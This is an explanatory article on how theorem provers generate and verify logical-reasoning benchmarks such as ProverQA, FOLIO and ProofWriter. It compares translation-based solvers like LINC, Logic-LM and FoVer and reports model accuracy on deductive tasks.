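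The paper's example starts with a goal f₃ that should be True. The program picks a rule that mentions f₃, (f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃, from a pool of rule patterns. It then needs values for f₁ and f₂ that entail f₃ when combined with the rule.

Prover9 can only test values that the program proposes, although Qi and colleagues describe it as calculating these values. It cannot prove f₁ from the rule and f₃, because the rule also holds when f₃ is true and f₁ is false. If f₁ and f₂ are both true, f₃ follows. If either is false, the condition of the rule is false, so the rule holds whether or not f₃ is true, and f₃ is Uncertain. The only pair that works is f₁ True and f₂ True.

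Next, f₁ becomes the target. The program picks the rule f₅ → (f₁ ⊕ f₄), which leaves four combinations of values to test:

| f₅ | f₄ | Do the rule and these values entail f₁? | Do they entail ¬f₁? | Label of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | yes | False |
| true | false | yes | no | True |
| false | true | no | no | Uncertain |
| false | false | no | no | Uncertain |

When f₅ is true, exactly one of f₁ and f₄ is true. When f₅ is false, the rule places no restriction on f₁. The program therefore has to set f₅ to True and f₄ to False to make f₁ True.

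Filling in the whole table takes eight queries to Prover9, two for each row. The paper does not print the queries that ProverGen sends, but a query for the second row could look like this:

```
formulas(assumptions).
  F5(sawyer) -> ((F1(sawyer) | F4(sawyer)) & -(F1(sawyer) & F4(sawyer))).
  F5(sawyer).
  -F4(sawyer).
end_of_list.

formulas(goals).
  F1(sawyer).
end_of_list.
```

A program can save time by stopping at the first row that gives the required label, but it should still check whether the conclusion and its negation each follow from the premises. Suppose the rule is f₇ → (f₁ ∧ f₈), a pattern that ProverGen uses for sentences such as "All playful cats are fluffy and love attention." If the row sets f₇ to True and f₈ to False, the premises are inconsistent, because the rule makes f₈ true whenever f₇ is. Prover9 can then prove both f₁ and ¬f₁, because anything follows from inconsistent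 premises. A program that checked only f₁ would miss the contradiction and build a problem on it, but checking ¬f₁ as well would reveal it.

If the program rejects such combinations, a tree for a True or False goal also shows that its premises are consistent. When every fact has the value that the tree assigns to it, each rule is true, because the rule and the chosen values can be true together and leave only one possible value for the target. The premises are therefore all true at once. This argument works only if every new rule brings in new facts, because two branches that shared a fact might need it to have opposite values.

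In the Sawyer problem, the next target is f₄, which has to be False. The rule f₄ ⊕ f₆ achieves this if f₆ is True. The program can then stop and state the remaining facts directly. The finished skeleton has three rules and three facts:

- (f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃
- f₅ → (f₁ ⊕ f₄)
- f₄ ⊕ f₆
- f₂, f₅ and f₆

The problem does not state f₁ or f₄, so a solver has to work them out before reaching f₃. The released code lets users set how soon a branch may end in a stated fact and choose one of three difficulty levels.

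Because the program picks the label first, the user can also set the shares of True, False and Uncertain problems. The instructions give 40%, 30% and 30% as an example. The table above would also work for a False goal, with f₅ and f₄ both true. Another setting controls the shares of goals that are single facts and compound statements, with 70% and 30% as the example.

### Distractions

A solver could do well on such problems by using every premise, so ProverGen adds two types of distraction. One type is a fact or rule about somebody else, such as the fact in the Sawyer problem that Alice is a poet. This fact cannot settle anything about Sawyer if every predicate describes a single individual and every rule covers either everyone or one named individual. Whatever Alice is like, Sawyer can then have any combination of attributes that the premises about him allow. The only risk is that the facts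 about Alice contradict a rule about everyone, which would make the premises inconsistent.

The other type is about the problem's subject and connects to the main chain of reasoning, but doesn't help prove the conclusion. The paper's example is the rule (d₁ ⊕ d₂) → f₁, where d₁ is True and d₂ is Uncertain.

The Sawyer problem has a rule of this form: anyone who practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. In a variant where Sawyer practises waltz and the other premises entail that he does not have good dance skills, he must also master tango. "Sawyer masters tango" would then be True in the assembled problem, although it was Uncertain when the program designed the distraction.

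When f₁ is True, distractions can create a shortcut. Suppose two distractions state that Sawyer practises waltz and that he does not master tango. His dance skills then follow in one step instead of the intended two. The label stays the same, and a solver can validly use the distractions, but a medium problem with three steps has become an easy one with two. If the main chain made f₁ False, the same two statements would contradict that chain.

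To detect any of this, a program has to give the prover the complete list of premises rather than check one rule at a time.

### The check on the complete problem

Qi and colleagues report that, for each problem, ProverGen passes the core premises and the distractions together to Prover9 and confirms that they give the goal its stored label.

For an Uncertain goal, the check requires that Prover9 can prove neither the goal nor its negation from the full list of premises. This would catch the case of the tango. It would also reject inconsistent premises, because Prover9 would prove both statements from them. For a True or False goal, inconsistent premises will pass if the program looks only for the proof it expects. The paper's description of the check does not mention a separate test for consistency, but also trying to prove the opposite statement would provide one with little extra computation.

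*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a generator with stricter rules. It works in propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, and uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a formula true. The solver must confirm that the premises are consistent, that they entail the goal, and that they no longer entail it if any one of them is removed.

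ProverGen cannot require every premise to be necessary, because it deliberately adds unnecessary ones. But it could test the core premises by removing them one at a time from the full list. If the goal still follows without one of them, the problem has a second solution missing from the stored steps. This test would detect the waltz shortcut, since the goal would still follow without the fact that Sawyer is a poet.

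The released code has a separate switch for each type of distraction, so a user can produce the same problem with both, one or neither. The versions don't each need a separate check from scratch. If the core premises entail the goal and the full list of premises is consistent, the goal is True in every version. A goal that is Uncertain under the full list stays Uncertain when distractions are removed.

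### From formulas to English

Llama 3.1 70B then translates the formulas one by one. The prompt contains the formula, the background story, the predicates already in use and some worked examples. One worked example is about Moriarty, a large cat who lives in a bookstore. Its formula is ∀x (F7(x) → (is_fluffy(x) ∧ F8(x))), where "is fluffy" comes from an earlier rule. The model has to replace F7 and F8 with predicates of at most five words that make the rule sound like common sense. The sample answer uses "playful" and "love attention".

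The prompt also lists words that the model may not repeat or replace with words of similar meaning. Prover9 would treat predicates such as "friendly" and "kind" as unrelated, while a reader would naturally infer one from the other. The prompt forbids the word "not" as well, apparently so that a negation appears in the English only where the formula has one.

The model writes a universal and a specific version of each rule. In the Moriarty problem, the universal version is that all playful cats are fluffy and love attention, and the specific version is that if Moriarty is playful, he is fluffy and loves attention. The pipeline uses the universal version if the model judges that it agrees with common sense, and otherwise uses the specific version. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails this test because there are other professions, so the Sawyer problem applies the rule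 only to Sawyer.

Choosing between the universal and specific versions of a rule makes little difference to the logic when the goal is about one named individual and the predicates are of the simple kind described above. A rule about everyone affects Sawyer only through what it states about Sawyer, and the specific rule states the same thing. The exception is again when a rule contradicts a distraction. If the problem stated that Alice was neither a musician nor a poet, only the universal rule would contradict that statement. A pipeline that chooses the universal version after running its final check should therefore run the check again.

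### The Sawyer problem, step by step

The finished problem asks whether Sawyer is a successful dancer. These are its eight premises, slightly shortened, with a formula for each:

| | Premise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. | ∀x ((Waltz(x) ⊕ Tango(x)) → Dance(x)) |
| 2 | Sawyer has charisma. | Charisma(sawyer) |
| 3 | Sawyer is a performer. | Performer(sawyer) |
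| 4 | If Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer. | (Dance(sawyer) ∧ Charisma(sawyer)) → Success(sawyer) |
| 5 | Sawyer is either a musician or a poet, but not both. | Musician(sawyer) ⊕ Poet(sawyer) |
| 6 | Alice is a poet. | Poet(alice) |
| 7 | Sawyer is a poet. | Poet(sawyer) |
| 8 | If Sawyer is a performer, he is skilled at dancing or a musician, but not both. | Performer(sawyer) → (Dance(sawyer) ⊕ Musician(sawyer)) |

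The goal is Success(sawyer). Apart from the distractions in premises 1 and 6, the problem is the skeleton built above, with Dance for f₁, Charisma for f₂, Success for f₃, Musician for f₄, Performer for f₅ and Poet for f₆.

The solution stored with the problem has three steps:

1. Sawyer is a poet (premise 7), and he is a musician or a poet but not both (premise 5). So he is not a musician.
2. Sawyer is a performer (premise 3), so he is skilled at dancing or a musician but not both (premise 8). He is not a musician, so he has good dance skills.
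3. Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma (premise 2), so he is a successful dancer (premise 4).

These steps follow the tree from the bottom up. Step 2, for example, derives f₁ from the rule f₅ → (f₁ ⊕ f₄), with f₅ True and f₄ False. The program selected the table row with these values when it added the rule. Prover9 therefore checks each inference during construction, and the pipeline gets the reasoning steps without asking a language model to solve the problem.

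Prover9's own proof runs in the opposite direction. Prover9 adds the clause ¬Success(sawyer) and can resolve it with premises 4 and 2 to get ¬Dance(sawyer). Combining this with premises 8 and 3 gives Musician(sawyer). Premise 5 then gives ¬Poet(sawyer), which contradicts premise 7.

Counting the possible cases confirms this result. The formulas mention eight attributes that Sawyer may have or lack, so there are 256 combinations, and the premises allow only four. In all four, Sawyer is a charismatic poet, a performer, a skilled and successful dancer and not a musician. They differ only in whether he practises waltz and whether he masters tango. The goal is true in all four, so the label True is correct. The premises are also consistent, since these combinations satisfy them and Alice can be a poet with no other attributes. The problem would also pass the test for necessary premises, because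 removing any of the six core premises makes the goal Uncertain.

Writing the formulas required one decision about English, which was to treat "skilled at dancing" in premise 8 and "good dance skills" in premises 1 and 4 as the same property. The table uses the predicate Dance for both, as the stored solution does. With two different predicates, step 2 would not provide what step 3 needs, and Prover9 would find the goal Uncertain.

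### What ProverQA contains

ProverQA has 500 problems at each of three levels, which differ mainly in the number of reasoning steps:

| Level | Problems | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 1–2 |
| Medium | 500 | 3–5 |
| Hard | 500 | 6–9 |

The hard problems also require more backward reasoning. For instance, given f₁ → f₂ and the fact that f₂ is false, a solver has to conclude that f₁ is false. The step counts may not be exact, since the paper's example of a hard problem, about a dog called Buster, has only five numbered steps. Every problem contains both types of distraction, in random numbers, and its premises are in random order. The order doesn't change what the premises entail, but it prevents a solver from simply following the text from top to bottom.

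In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) removed the Uncertain problems and split the rest into 769 for training and 192 for testing, 64 from each level. They kept 961 of the 1,500 problems, so the other 539, or 36%, must have the label Uncertain.

The paper also includes a complete record from the dataset. It contains the premises in English, the question, the three answer options, the correct answer, the reasoning steps, and a formula for each premise and for the goal. One premise is that someone called Brecken has experienced heartbreak. The other is that he either has experienced heartbreak or has never experienced it, but not both. The goal, that he has never experienced it, is labeled False. A reader can reach that answer without the second premise, but Prover9 can't, because the formulas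 use has_experienced_heartbreak and has_never_experienced_heartbreak as two separate predicates. The prompt's ban on "not" evidently did not stop the model from choosing "never".

Storing the formulas has made ProverQA useful to other researchers. Chen and colleagues use it to train models whose individual reasoning steps a program can check, as do Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. Both groups give the model each premise in English and as a formula, so it does not have to translate the premises itself. ProverGen can also produce new problems when the old ones have become too easy or have leaked into training data. Chen and colleagues generated 128 harder problems, using a different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to write the background stories.

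The script that assembles the problems can also create variants of existing ones. It can turn each reasoning step into a separate question, such as whether Sawyer is a musician. It can also replace the goal with a random fact to get an Uncertain problem, but the new goal needs the same two queries as the original because some facts can be proved or disproved from the premises. Given the eight premises, for example, "Sawyer masters tango" is Uncertain, but "Sawyer is a musician" is False. A language model can also paraphrase the sentences to produce a variant.

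### Which stages the prover sees

Prover9 works only on formulas, so it has no part in most of the stages that produce the text:

| Stage | Who or what does it | What Prover9 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Background story | language model | nothing |
| Logic skeleton | program with a pool of rules | that each rule and its facts give the intended label |
| Distractions | program with a pool of rules | that the goal keeps its label when they are included |
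| Choice of predicates | language model | nothing |
| Translation into English | language model | nothing |
| Universal or specific version | language model | nothing about common sense |
| Paraphrases | language model | nothing |

ProverGen uses a simpler program to check that the names and predicates in each formula also appear in its English translation. The translation of Poet(sawyer), for example, has to mention both Sawyer and "poet". Qi and colleagues also read 60 of the problems and found no translation errors. But the automatic test doesn't check the words that connect the names and predicates. If the model left "but not both" out of premise 5, the sentence would still pass, because it would mention Sawyer, "musician" and "poet". Sawyer could then be both a poet and a musician, in which case premise 8 would rule out his dance skills. The correct answer to the English problem would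 be Uncertain, but the stored label, which Prover9 had confirmed for the formulas, would still be True.

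## Where else in a data pipeline can the prover stand?

ProverGen generates formulas first and then translates them into English, which can introduce mistakes. Other pipelines use a prover, or a simpler program, at a different stage. Some work entirely in formal logic. Others start from English written by a person or a language model, and mistakes can enter when that text is translated into logic. Provers can also grade reasoning that a model has already produced.

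### Rule templates

In the simplest design, a program puts its facts and rules into English with fixed templates, so no language model is needed. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) used this method to build RuleTaker, which Tafjord and colleagues later extended into ProofWriter. Models trained on RuleTaker answered 99% of test questions correctly, and scored above 95% on questions that needed much longer chains of rules than any they had seen in training.

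The English in such a dataset rarely deviates from the formulas, because each template fits only one form of fact or rule, but the templates also make it monotonous. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues counted 101 different words and 48 sentence-level logical structures in RuleTaker's 500,000 questions. They counted 4,351 words and 76 structures in FOLIO, which is several hundred times smaller.

PrOntoQA, which Abulhair Saparov and He He published in 2023, has a version with invented nouns, so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge. In an example that Lam and colleagues reprint, Wren is a tumpus, and the question is whether Wren is not metallic. Every tumpus is a wumpus, every wumpus is a rompus, every rompus is an impus, every impus is a dumpus, and no dumpus is metallic. Five steps lead to the answer True. The premise that every zumpus is metallic is a distraction. For every PrOntoQA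 question, a solver needs only *modus ponens*, the rule that goes from A and A → B to B.

Simple sentences can together pose a hard problem. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's language can express any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem about choosing truth values, and uses random 3SAT instances to find difficult sets of rules.

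The labels in RuleTaker and ProofWriter come from the program that applies the rules, so their accuracy depends on which conclusions that program can derive. In ProofWriter's lion example, the program missed a conclusion that Prover9 would have proved.

### Deriving theorems by saturation

*Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) also starts with formulas, but it uses real mathematics and no English. It takes axioms for algebra, fields, geometry, set theory and topology from TPTP's library of problems for theorem provers.

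Provers are normally given a goal to prove, but Quesnel and Sileo give the prover E only the axioms. E combines clauses, adds the results to its collection, and then combines those too. This process is called *saturation*, and it is complete when further inferences add nothing new. With rich axioms the number of clauses grows too fast to reach that point, so in practice E stops at a time limit. Every clause it has derived by then follows from the axioms and is therefore a theorem. E also records which clauses each one was derived from, so the output is a graph that leads from the axioms to the theorems.

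Seven clauses from one of the published examples show how this works. Here x, y and z are sets, w is anything that may belong to a set, and comp(y), the complement of y, contains everything not in y. If x and y overlap, f(x, y) is a member of both.

1. Disjoint(x, y) ∨ In(f(x, y), x) (axiom)
2. Disjoint(x, y) ∨ In(f(x, y), y) (axiom)
3. ¬In(w, comp(y)) ∨ ¬In(w, y) (axiom)
4. ¬Subset(x, y) ∨ ¬In(w, x) ∨ In(w, y) (axiom)
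5. Disjoint(x, comp(y)) ∨ ¬In(f(x, comp(y)), y) (from 2 and 3)
6. Disjoint(x, y) ∨ ¬Subset(x, z) ∨ In(f(x, y), z) (from 1 and 4)
7. Disjoint(x, comp(y)) ∨ ¬Subset(x, y) (from 5 and 6)

Clause 7 means that if x is a subset of y, then x shares no elements with the complement of y. E was not given this statement as a goal, but derived it because the clauses could be combined.

Most of what E derives is trivial or unwieldy, so a program called AGInTRater scores the clauses. It gives lower scores to long clauses, and higher scores to clauses that combine symbols rarely found together in the axioms and to clauses from which many other interesting ones are derived. Quesnel and Sileo keep the highest-scoring clauses, without claiming that the scores match a mathematician's taste.

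To turn the graph into an entailment problem, the pipeline then takes a theorem and a set of clauses that prove it, and adds, removes or replaces a few clauses. The solver has to decide whether the altered premises still entail the theorem, and the prover Vampire supplies the label. In the published example, the premises are clauses 5 and 6, which together entail clause 7, and two irrelevant clauses, so the answer is True. Without clause 5, the answer would be False. False means that the theorem does not follow from the premises, so it covers cases that the other datasets would label either False or Uncertain.

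Quesnel and Sileo describe these labels as having "100% confidence up to Vampire timeouts". Timeouts cast doubt only on the False labels, since a True label rests on a proof. Because the axioms contain functions such as f and comp, Vampire may search forever when a theorem does not follow from them. They do not specify which label a problem gets if Vampire runs out of time. If it is labeled False, some of the False labels will be wrong.

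A model finder could remove some of this doubt. Without clause 5, the example has a countermodel with a single object, in which every statement with Subset or In is true and every statement with Disjoint is false. The remaining premises are all true in this countermodel and clause 7 is false, which establishes the label.

Timeouts also affect a second type of problem, in which the model has to pick the smallest set of premises that proves a theorem. The pipeline finds the answer by dropping premises one by one and keeping those without which Vampire finds no proof, so it may keep an unnecessary premise because Vampire ran out of time. Even with unlimited time, this method finds a set in which every premise is needed, but the pool may contain a smaller set, especially after the pipeline adds distracting premises from the same field. A model that picked the smaller set would lose marks.

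In a third type of problem, the solver gets the clauses of a proof in random order and has to work out which ones led to which. The difficulty of all three types is easy to adjust. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 93% on the easiest problems and 44% on the hardest. At high effort, it recovered all 18 links of a proof in topology.

Because the pipeline has no language model, no formula can be mistranslated. The prover still cannot check the few English words around the formulas. The instructions for the example above describe its axioms as coming from algebra, although they are about sets, but this error does not affect the label. A larger drawback of the design is that its problems give a model no practice in reading ordinary sentences, and Quesnel and Sileo leave open whether skill with clauses carries over to English.

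### Formulas written by hand

In FOLIO, people do the work that a language model does in ProverGen. The annotators, students and researchers with training in logic, spent 980 hours on the dataset, about two hours per story.

FOLIO's annotators wrote its stories in two ways. For 304 of them, they opened random Wikipedia pages for ideas, then wrote the premises, conclusions, labels and formulas from scratch. For the other 183, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues first chained together valid syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All M are P; all S are M; so all S are P". The annotators then replaced the letters with words that made a plausible story. Although FOLIO is known for its human writing, nearly half of its conclusions come from these stories, which started as formulas.

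Several rounds of review followed. Reviewers found factual errors or bias in 39% of the stories and rewrote them, sometimes by narrowing a claim. For instance, "All science fiction comes from an imaginative process" became a statement about all the science fiction that Dan knows. The reviewers chose "either … or" to express the exclusive or. They compared each sentence with its formula and added premises that a human reader would take for granted, such as that a place in a city is also in the city's country.

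A program checked the logic only after that. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues used a small inference engine from an AI course at Stanford rather than Prover9 or another well-known prover, and wrote a converter to translate the formulas into its notation. The engine checked the syntax and whether the formulas gave each conclusion the label the annotator had assigned.

A FOLIO annotator can also judge the label by reading the English, whereas ProverGen's program computes the label from the formulas, so the two can hardly disagree. If a FOLIO formula leaves out "but not both", the engine may return a different label from the annotator's, which exposes the mistake. Agreement is therefore some evidence, though weak, that the formulas match the text. The check misses an error when the annotator makes the same mistake in both the formula and the label, or when the faulty formula doesn't affect the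 label. *LINC* reports errors in 22 of the 204 validation problems, even after all these reviews.

### Letting a language model translate

Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, use a language model to translate problems from English into a formal language and a solver to do the reasoning. Both were built to answer questions rather than produce data, but the same method can label new problems that exist only in English, so its typical errors matter for data too.

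*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used different solvers for different kinds of problems. It used Prover9 for FOLIO, and Pyke, a program that applies if-then rules, for ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. It used Z3 for questions from law school admission tests, and a fourth program for puzzles about putting objects in order. With GPT-4 as the translator, accuracy on ProofWriter was 80%, compared with 68% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in English. Accuracy was also higher on FOLIO (79% against 71%) but lower on PrOntoQA (83% against 99%).

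When a solver rejects a formula, Logic-LM returns the error message to the model and asks for a correction. This raised the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that Prover9 could run from 80% to 86%. But the accuracy of those that ran stayed at about 80%, because an error message shows only that a formula is badly formed. Pan and colleagues point out that a well-formed formula can still misstate the problem. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) addresses both kinds of error, using first-order provers to help correct a model's translations of PrOntoQA problems.

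LINC instead has the model translate each problem ten times. Prover9 labels every translation it can parse, and the most common label becomes the answer. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98% on ProofWriter, 26 points more than GPT-4 reasoning in English. On FOLIO, where people wrote the sentences, LINC scored 72.5% and GPT-4 alone scored 75.3%, but the difference was not significant.

The two methods fail in different ways. One FOLIO problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Prover9 could not prove that Harry gains knowledge because the formulas lacked two facts. The problem never states that Harry is a person, and the formulas omit its statement that *Walden* is a book. *LINC* attributes the failure to the first fact, but adding that fact alone would not have been enough.

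Translations lose facts like these far more often than they add new ones, and a lost fact usually turns True or False into Uncertain. LINC answered Uncertain on 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for GPT-4 reasoning in English. LINC's True and False answers were right 93% of the time, while those from GPT-4 alone were right 81% of the time. A pipeline that labelled English problems this way could put a good deal of trust in True and False labels, but much less in Uncertain ones. Voting would not help if all ten translations left out the same fact.

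Since the two methods rarely make errors on the same problems, a pipeline could also run both and keep the problems on which they agree. Of the 182 FOLIO problems left after the faulty ones were removed, both methods were right on 108 and both were wrong on 21, so this filter would have kept 108 correct labels and at most 21 wrong ones. Of those 21 problems, 16 turned out to be ambiguous or badly stated.

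### The choice of solver, as of 2024

Logic-LM used different solvers for different datasets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the solver from that of the problems. Lam and colleagues gave the same problems to Z3, Prover9 and Pyke in 2024, with four models of that time as translators. They showed each model one worked example and allowed no corrections or guesses. These are the percentages of correct answers on ProofWriter's open-world questions:

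| Translator | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

Both Z3 and Prover9 can solve puzzles this small, so the gaps between their results reflect how well each model wrote each notation. When Lam and colleagues reran an older system that used Z3, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept leaving out a closing bracket, which cut the share of translations that ran from 99% to 20%. Other translations ran without an error but gave the wrong answer. Prover9 could run 87% of Gemini's translations, but only 62.5% of the answers were correct.

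On FOLIO, GPT-4o reached 66.5% accuracy with Prover9 and 36% with Z3. Pyke could not be used because it does not support exclusive or. Showing GPT-4o more worked examples did not improve on the 66.5% with Prover9. Accuracy was 58% with two examples and 62% with four.

These rankings are out of date, since newer models have replaced all four translators, and they were not stable at the time either. Lam and colleagues found that Pyke could run 99.8% of GPT-4o's ProofWriter translations. When *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) repeated Logic-LM's procedure with a version of GPT-4o, Pyke could run only 50.5%, largely because the model kept writing negation signs that Pyke does not accept. The wording of the prompt apparently mattered as much as the solver.

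### Checking a finished argument

FoVer, the system that Pei and colleagues built, checks whether the conclusion of a written argument follows from what comes before it. A language model reads the argument and writes a short Python program for Z3. The program contains the claims made in the text, definitions that relate the predicates to one another, and the conclusion. It can also contain "common knowledge", meaning facts that the text leaves unstated but the model considers necessary. The check then runs in this order:

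1. Z3 tests whether the claims are consistent. If they are not, FoVer reports a paradox and stops.
2. FoVer adds the definitions and drops any that cause a contradiction.
3. It adds the common knowledge, and stops if this contradicts the rest.
4. It rejects the program if the model has listed the conclusion itself among the definitions or the common knowledge.
5. Z3 tests whether the premises are consistent with the conclusion, and whether they are consistent with its negation.

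The consistency tests keep FoVer from certifying a conclusion merely because the premises contradict each other. Pei and colleagues tried the system on ProofWriter, FOLIO and REVEAL, a collection of reasoning that language models wrote and people graded. The REVEAL questions came from MuSiQue and StrategyQA. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first for GPT-4o and then for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Programs that failed to run count as wrong.

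| Dataset | Model alone | FoVer without common knowledge | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5 / 54.5 | 95.5 / 94.0 | 89.5 / 91.0 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 / 75.4 | 70.4 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 75.9 |
| REVEAL (MuSiQue) | 55.0 / 64.2 | 70.0 / 71.7 | 74.2 / 78.3 |
| REVEAL (StrategyQA) | 79.2 / 75.8 | 50.8 / 53.3 | 59.2 / 68.3 |

FoVer does best where the language is plainest. ProofWriter's sentences are easy to translate, and MuSiQue's questions are about specific facts. StrategyQA's questions are vaguer, and more than a quarter of the programs GPT-4o wrote for them failed to run. Adding common knowledge helps with real arguments, which always leave something unstated, but it hurts on ProofWriter, where the puzzles often contradict the real world, so the added facts clash with the claims.

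When the model adds common knowledge to the premises, Z3 proves that the conclusion follows from the text and those additions together. The label therefore applies to the longer list of premises, and a dataset should store that list or write the additions into the problem. The safeguard in step 4 catches an added premise that copies the conclusion, but not a made-up rule that leads directly to it.

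FoVer helped find errors in existing datasets. In ProofWriter, it returned True or False for some questions labeled Unknown, and when Pei and colleagues examined such cases by hand, FoVer was right. The cause was the same as in the lion example. The generator had also produced some contradictory sets of premises.

Pei and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 200 ProofWriter puzzles, each with 10 to 20 questions, into programs, and 197 of them ran. FoVer matched every stored label in about 157 of these. In the other 40 or so, the only differences were on some questions labelled Unknown, which FoVer answered True or False. If those answers are correct, about one puzzle in five contains at least one wrong label. Mistranslation could produce the same pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations gave nearly the same proportion.

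### Judging a model's own steps

In all the designs so far, the prover works on a whole problem or argument, but it can also check one step at a time. A model writes out its solution to a problem in steps, and the prover tries to prove each step from the premises and the earlier steps. A pipeline can use the results to grade the model, remove faulty reasoning traces from a training set, or reward the model during training. If the steps are in English, they have to be translated into formulas first, with the same risks as in LINC and FoVer. Some pipelines avoid this by having the model write each step as a formula.

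A prover can time out on a step that is correct but too large, and the model then loses credit for valid reasoning. A *proof checker* avoids this problem because it does not search. The model must name the rule and the earlier lines behind each new line, and the checker only confirms that the new line follows from those lines by that rule.

*Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (Xia, Atrey and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker of this kind for a small part of logic whose only connective is →. A program generates the problems backwards. It starts with a random goal g, picks a random formula f, and replaces g with two new goals, f and f → g, from which g follows by modus ponens. It repeats this several times and turns the remaining goals into premises. The proof is valid by construction, so the program needs no prover. The premises are always consistent, because formulas built only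 with → are all true when every atomic statement is true.

Xia and colleagues then give the premises and the goal to a language model, which must write its own proof. The checker accepts any valid proof, including those that a comparison with the stored proof would wrongly reject for looking different. It still certifies only the formulas. In a longer trace, a step can also be valid but contribute nothing to the answer.

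### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the formulas | Who writes the English | What is guaranteed | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule templates (RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA) | a program | a program with fixed patterns | the label is what the generator's rules produce | those rules may miss things that the premises entail |
| Saturation (Quesnel and Sileo) | TPTP's contributors and E | nobody | every True label has a proof | False labels, if Vampire ran out of time |
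| ProverGen | a program | a language model | the label is what the formulas entail | the wording and the choice of predicates |
| FOLIO | people | people | the label agrees with the formulas | the formulas may not match the sentences |
| Logic-LM and LINC | a language model | whoever wrote the problem | the answer follows from the translation, if the solver finished | the translation, especially when the answer is Uncertain |
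| FoVer | a language model | whoever wrote the argument | the verdict follows from the translation and the added common knowledge | the translation and the added facts |
| Judging a model's steps | the model, or a translator | the model, if there is any English | each accepted step follows from the formulas before it | the translation, and valid steps that lead nowhere |

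## How coherent is a language model's reasoning without a prover?

Qi and colleagues built ProverGen around a prover because language models "often fall short in maintaining logical coherence", especially over many steps. This could mean that models cannot reason logically at all, that they can but make too many mistakes, or only that nothing guarantees their answers. Better models will make the prover less necessary in a data pipeline if the problem is mistakes, but not if it is the lack of a guarantee.

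By late 2026, language models write long formal proofs that independent checkers accept, so the claim that they cannot reason logically is no longer tenable. Without tools, they still make mistakes on long problems, though far fewer than in 2024. There is still no guarantee that their unchecked reasoning is correct, and higher test scores cannot provide one.

### ProverQA scores since 2024

Qi and colleagues tested models from 2024 on ProverQA, giving each model two worked examples and telling it to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

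| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2 | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 73.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 |

Writing out the steps helped mainly on easy problems. Across seven models, it raised scores by an average of 13 points on easy problems and 4 on hard ones, compared with answering directly. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on hard problems when it answered directly (39%).

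Some of the difficulty had little to do with deduction. Qi and colleagues retested GPT-4o after removing the distractions, and again after also putting the premises in the order in which the solution uses them:

| Version of the problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 94.2 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| No distractions | 94.4 | 82.2 | 57.4 |
| No distractions, premises in order | 95.6 | 87.4 | 62.4 |

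Neither change alters the correct label. Together they recovered 12 of the 50 points GPT-4o had lost on hard problems, so roughly a quarter of its errors there came from having to find the right premises among the others. The remaining errors came from the longer chains, the backward reasoning that hard problems require, or faults in the problems.

Much smaller models now do far better. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), without worked examples, Gemma 4 31B scored 87% on the hard problems and Qwen3.5 27B scored 82% with its thinking mode off. Llama 3.1 70B, more than twice their size, scored 58% in the same test. It scored 75% with eight worked examples, while Qi and colleagues measured 47% with two, so the low scores of 2024 partly reflect the prompts.

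### Long chains of rules

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests much longer derivations than ProverQA, whose hardest problems take at most nine steps. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules. For example, the rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).` means that `p(X,Y)` is true if `q(Y,X)` and `s(X)` are both true. To answer a query, a solver finds the rule that concludes it and checks each of the rule's conditions in the same way, until only facts remain. The depth of a query is the number of rules on the longest path from the query down to a fact.

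Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program comes with one query that follows from it and one that doesn't because a necessary fact is wrong, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The programs contain no negation or loops, and each predicate is the conclusion of only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. A Prolog interpreter solves the largest in half a second.

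All eight models tested were close to perfect on shallow queries, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its score fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 continued to score well until about depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

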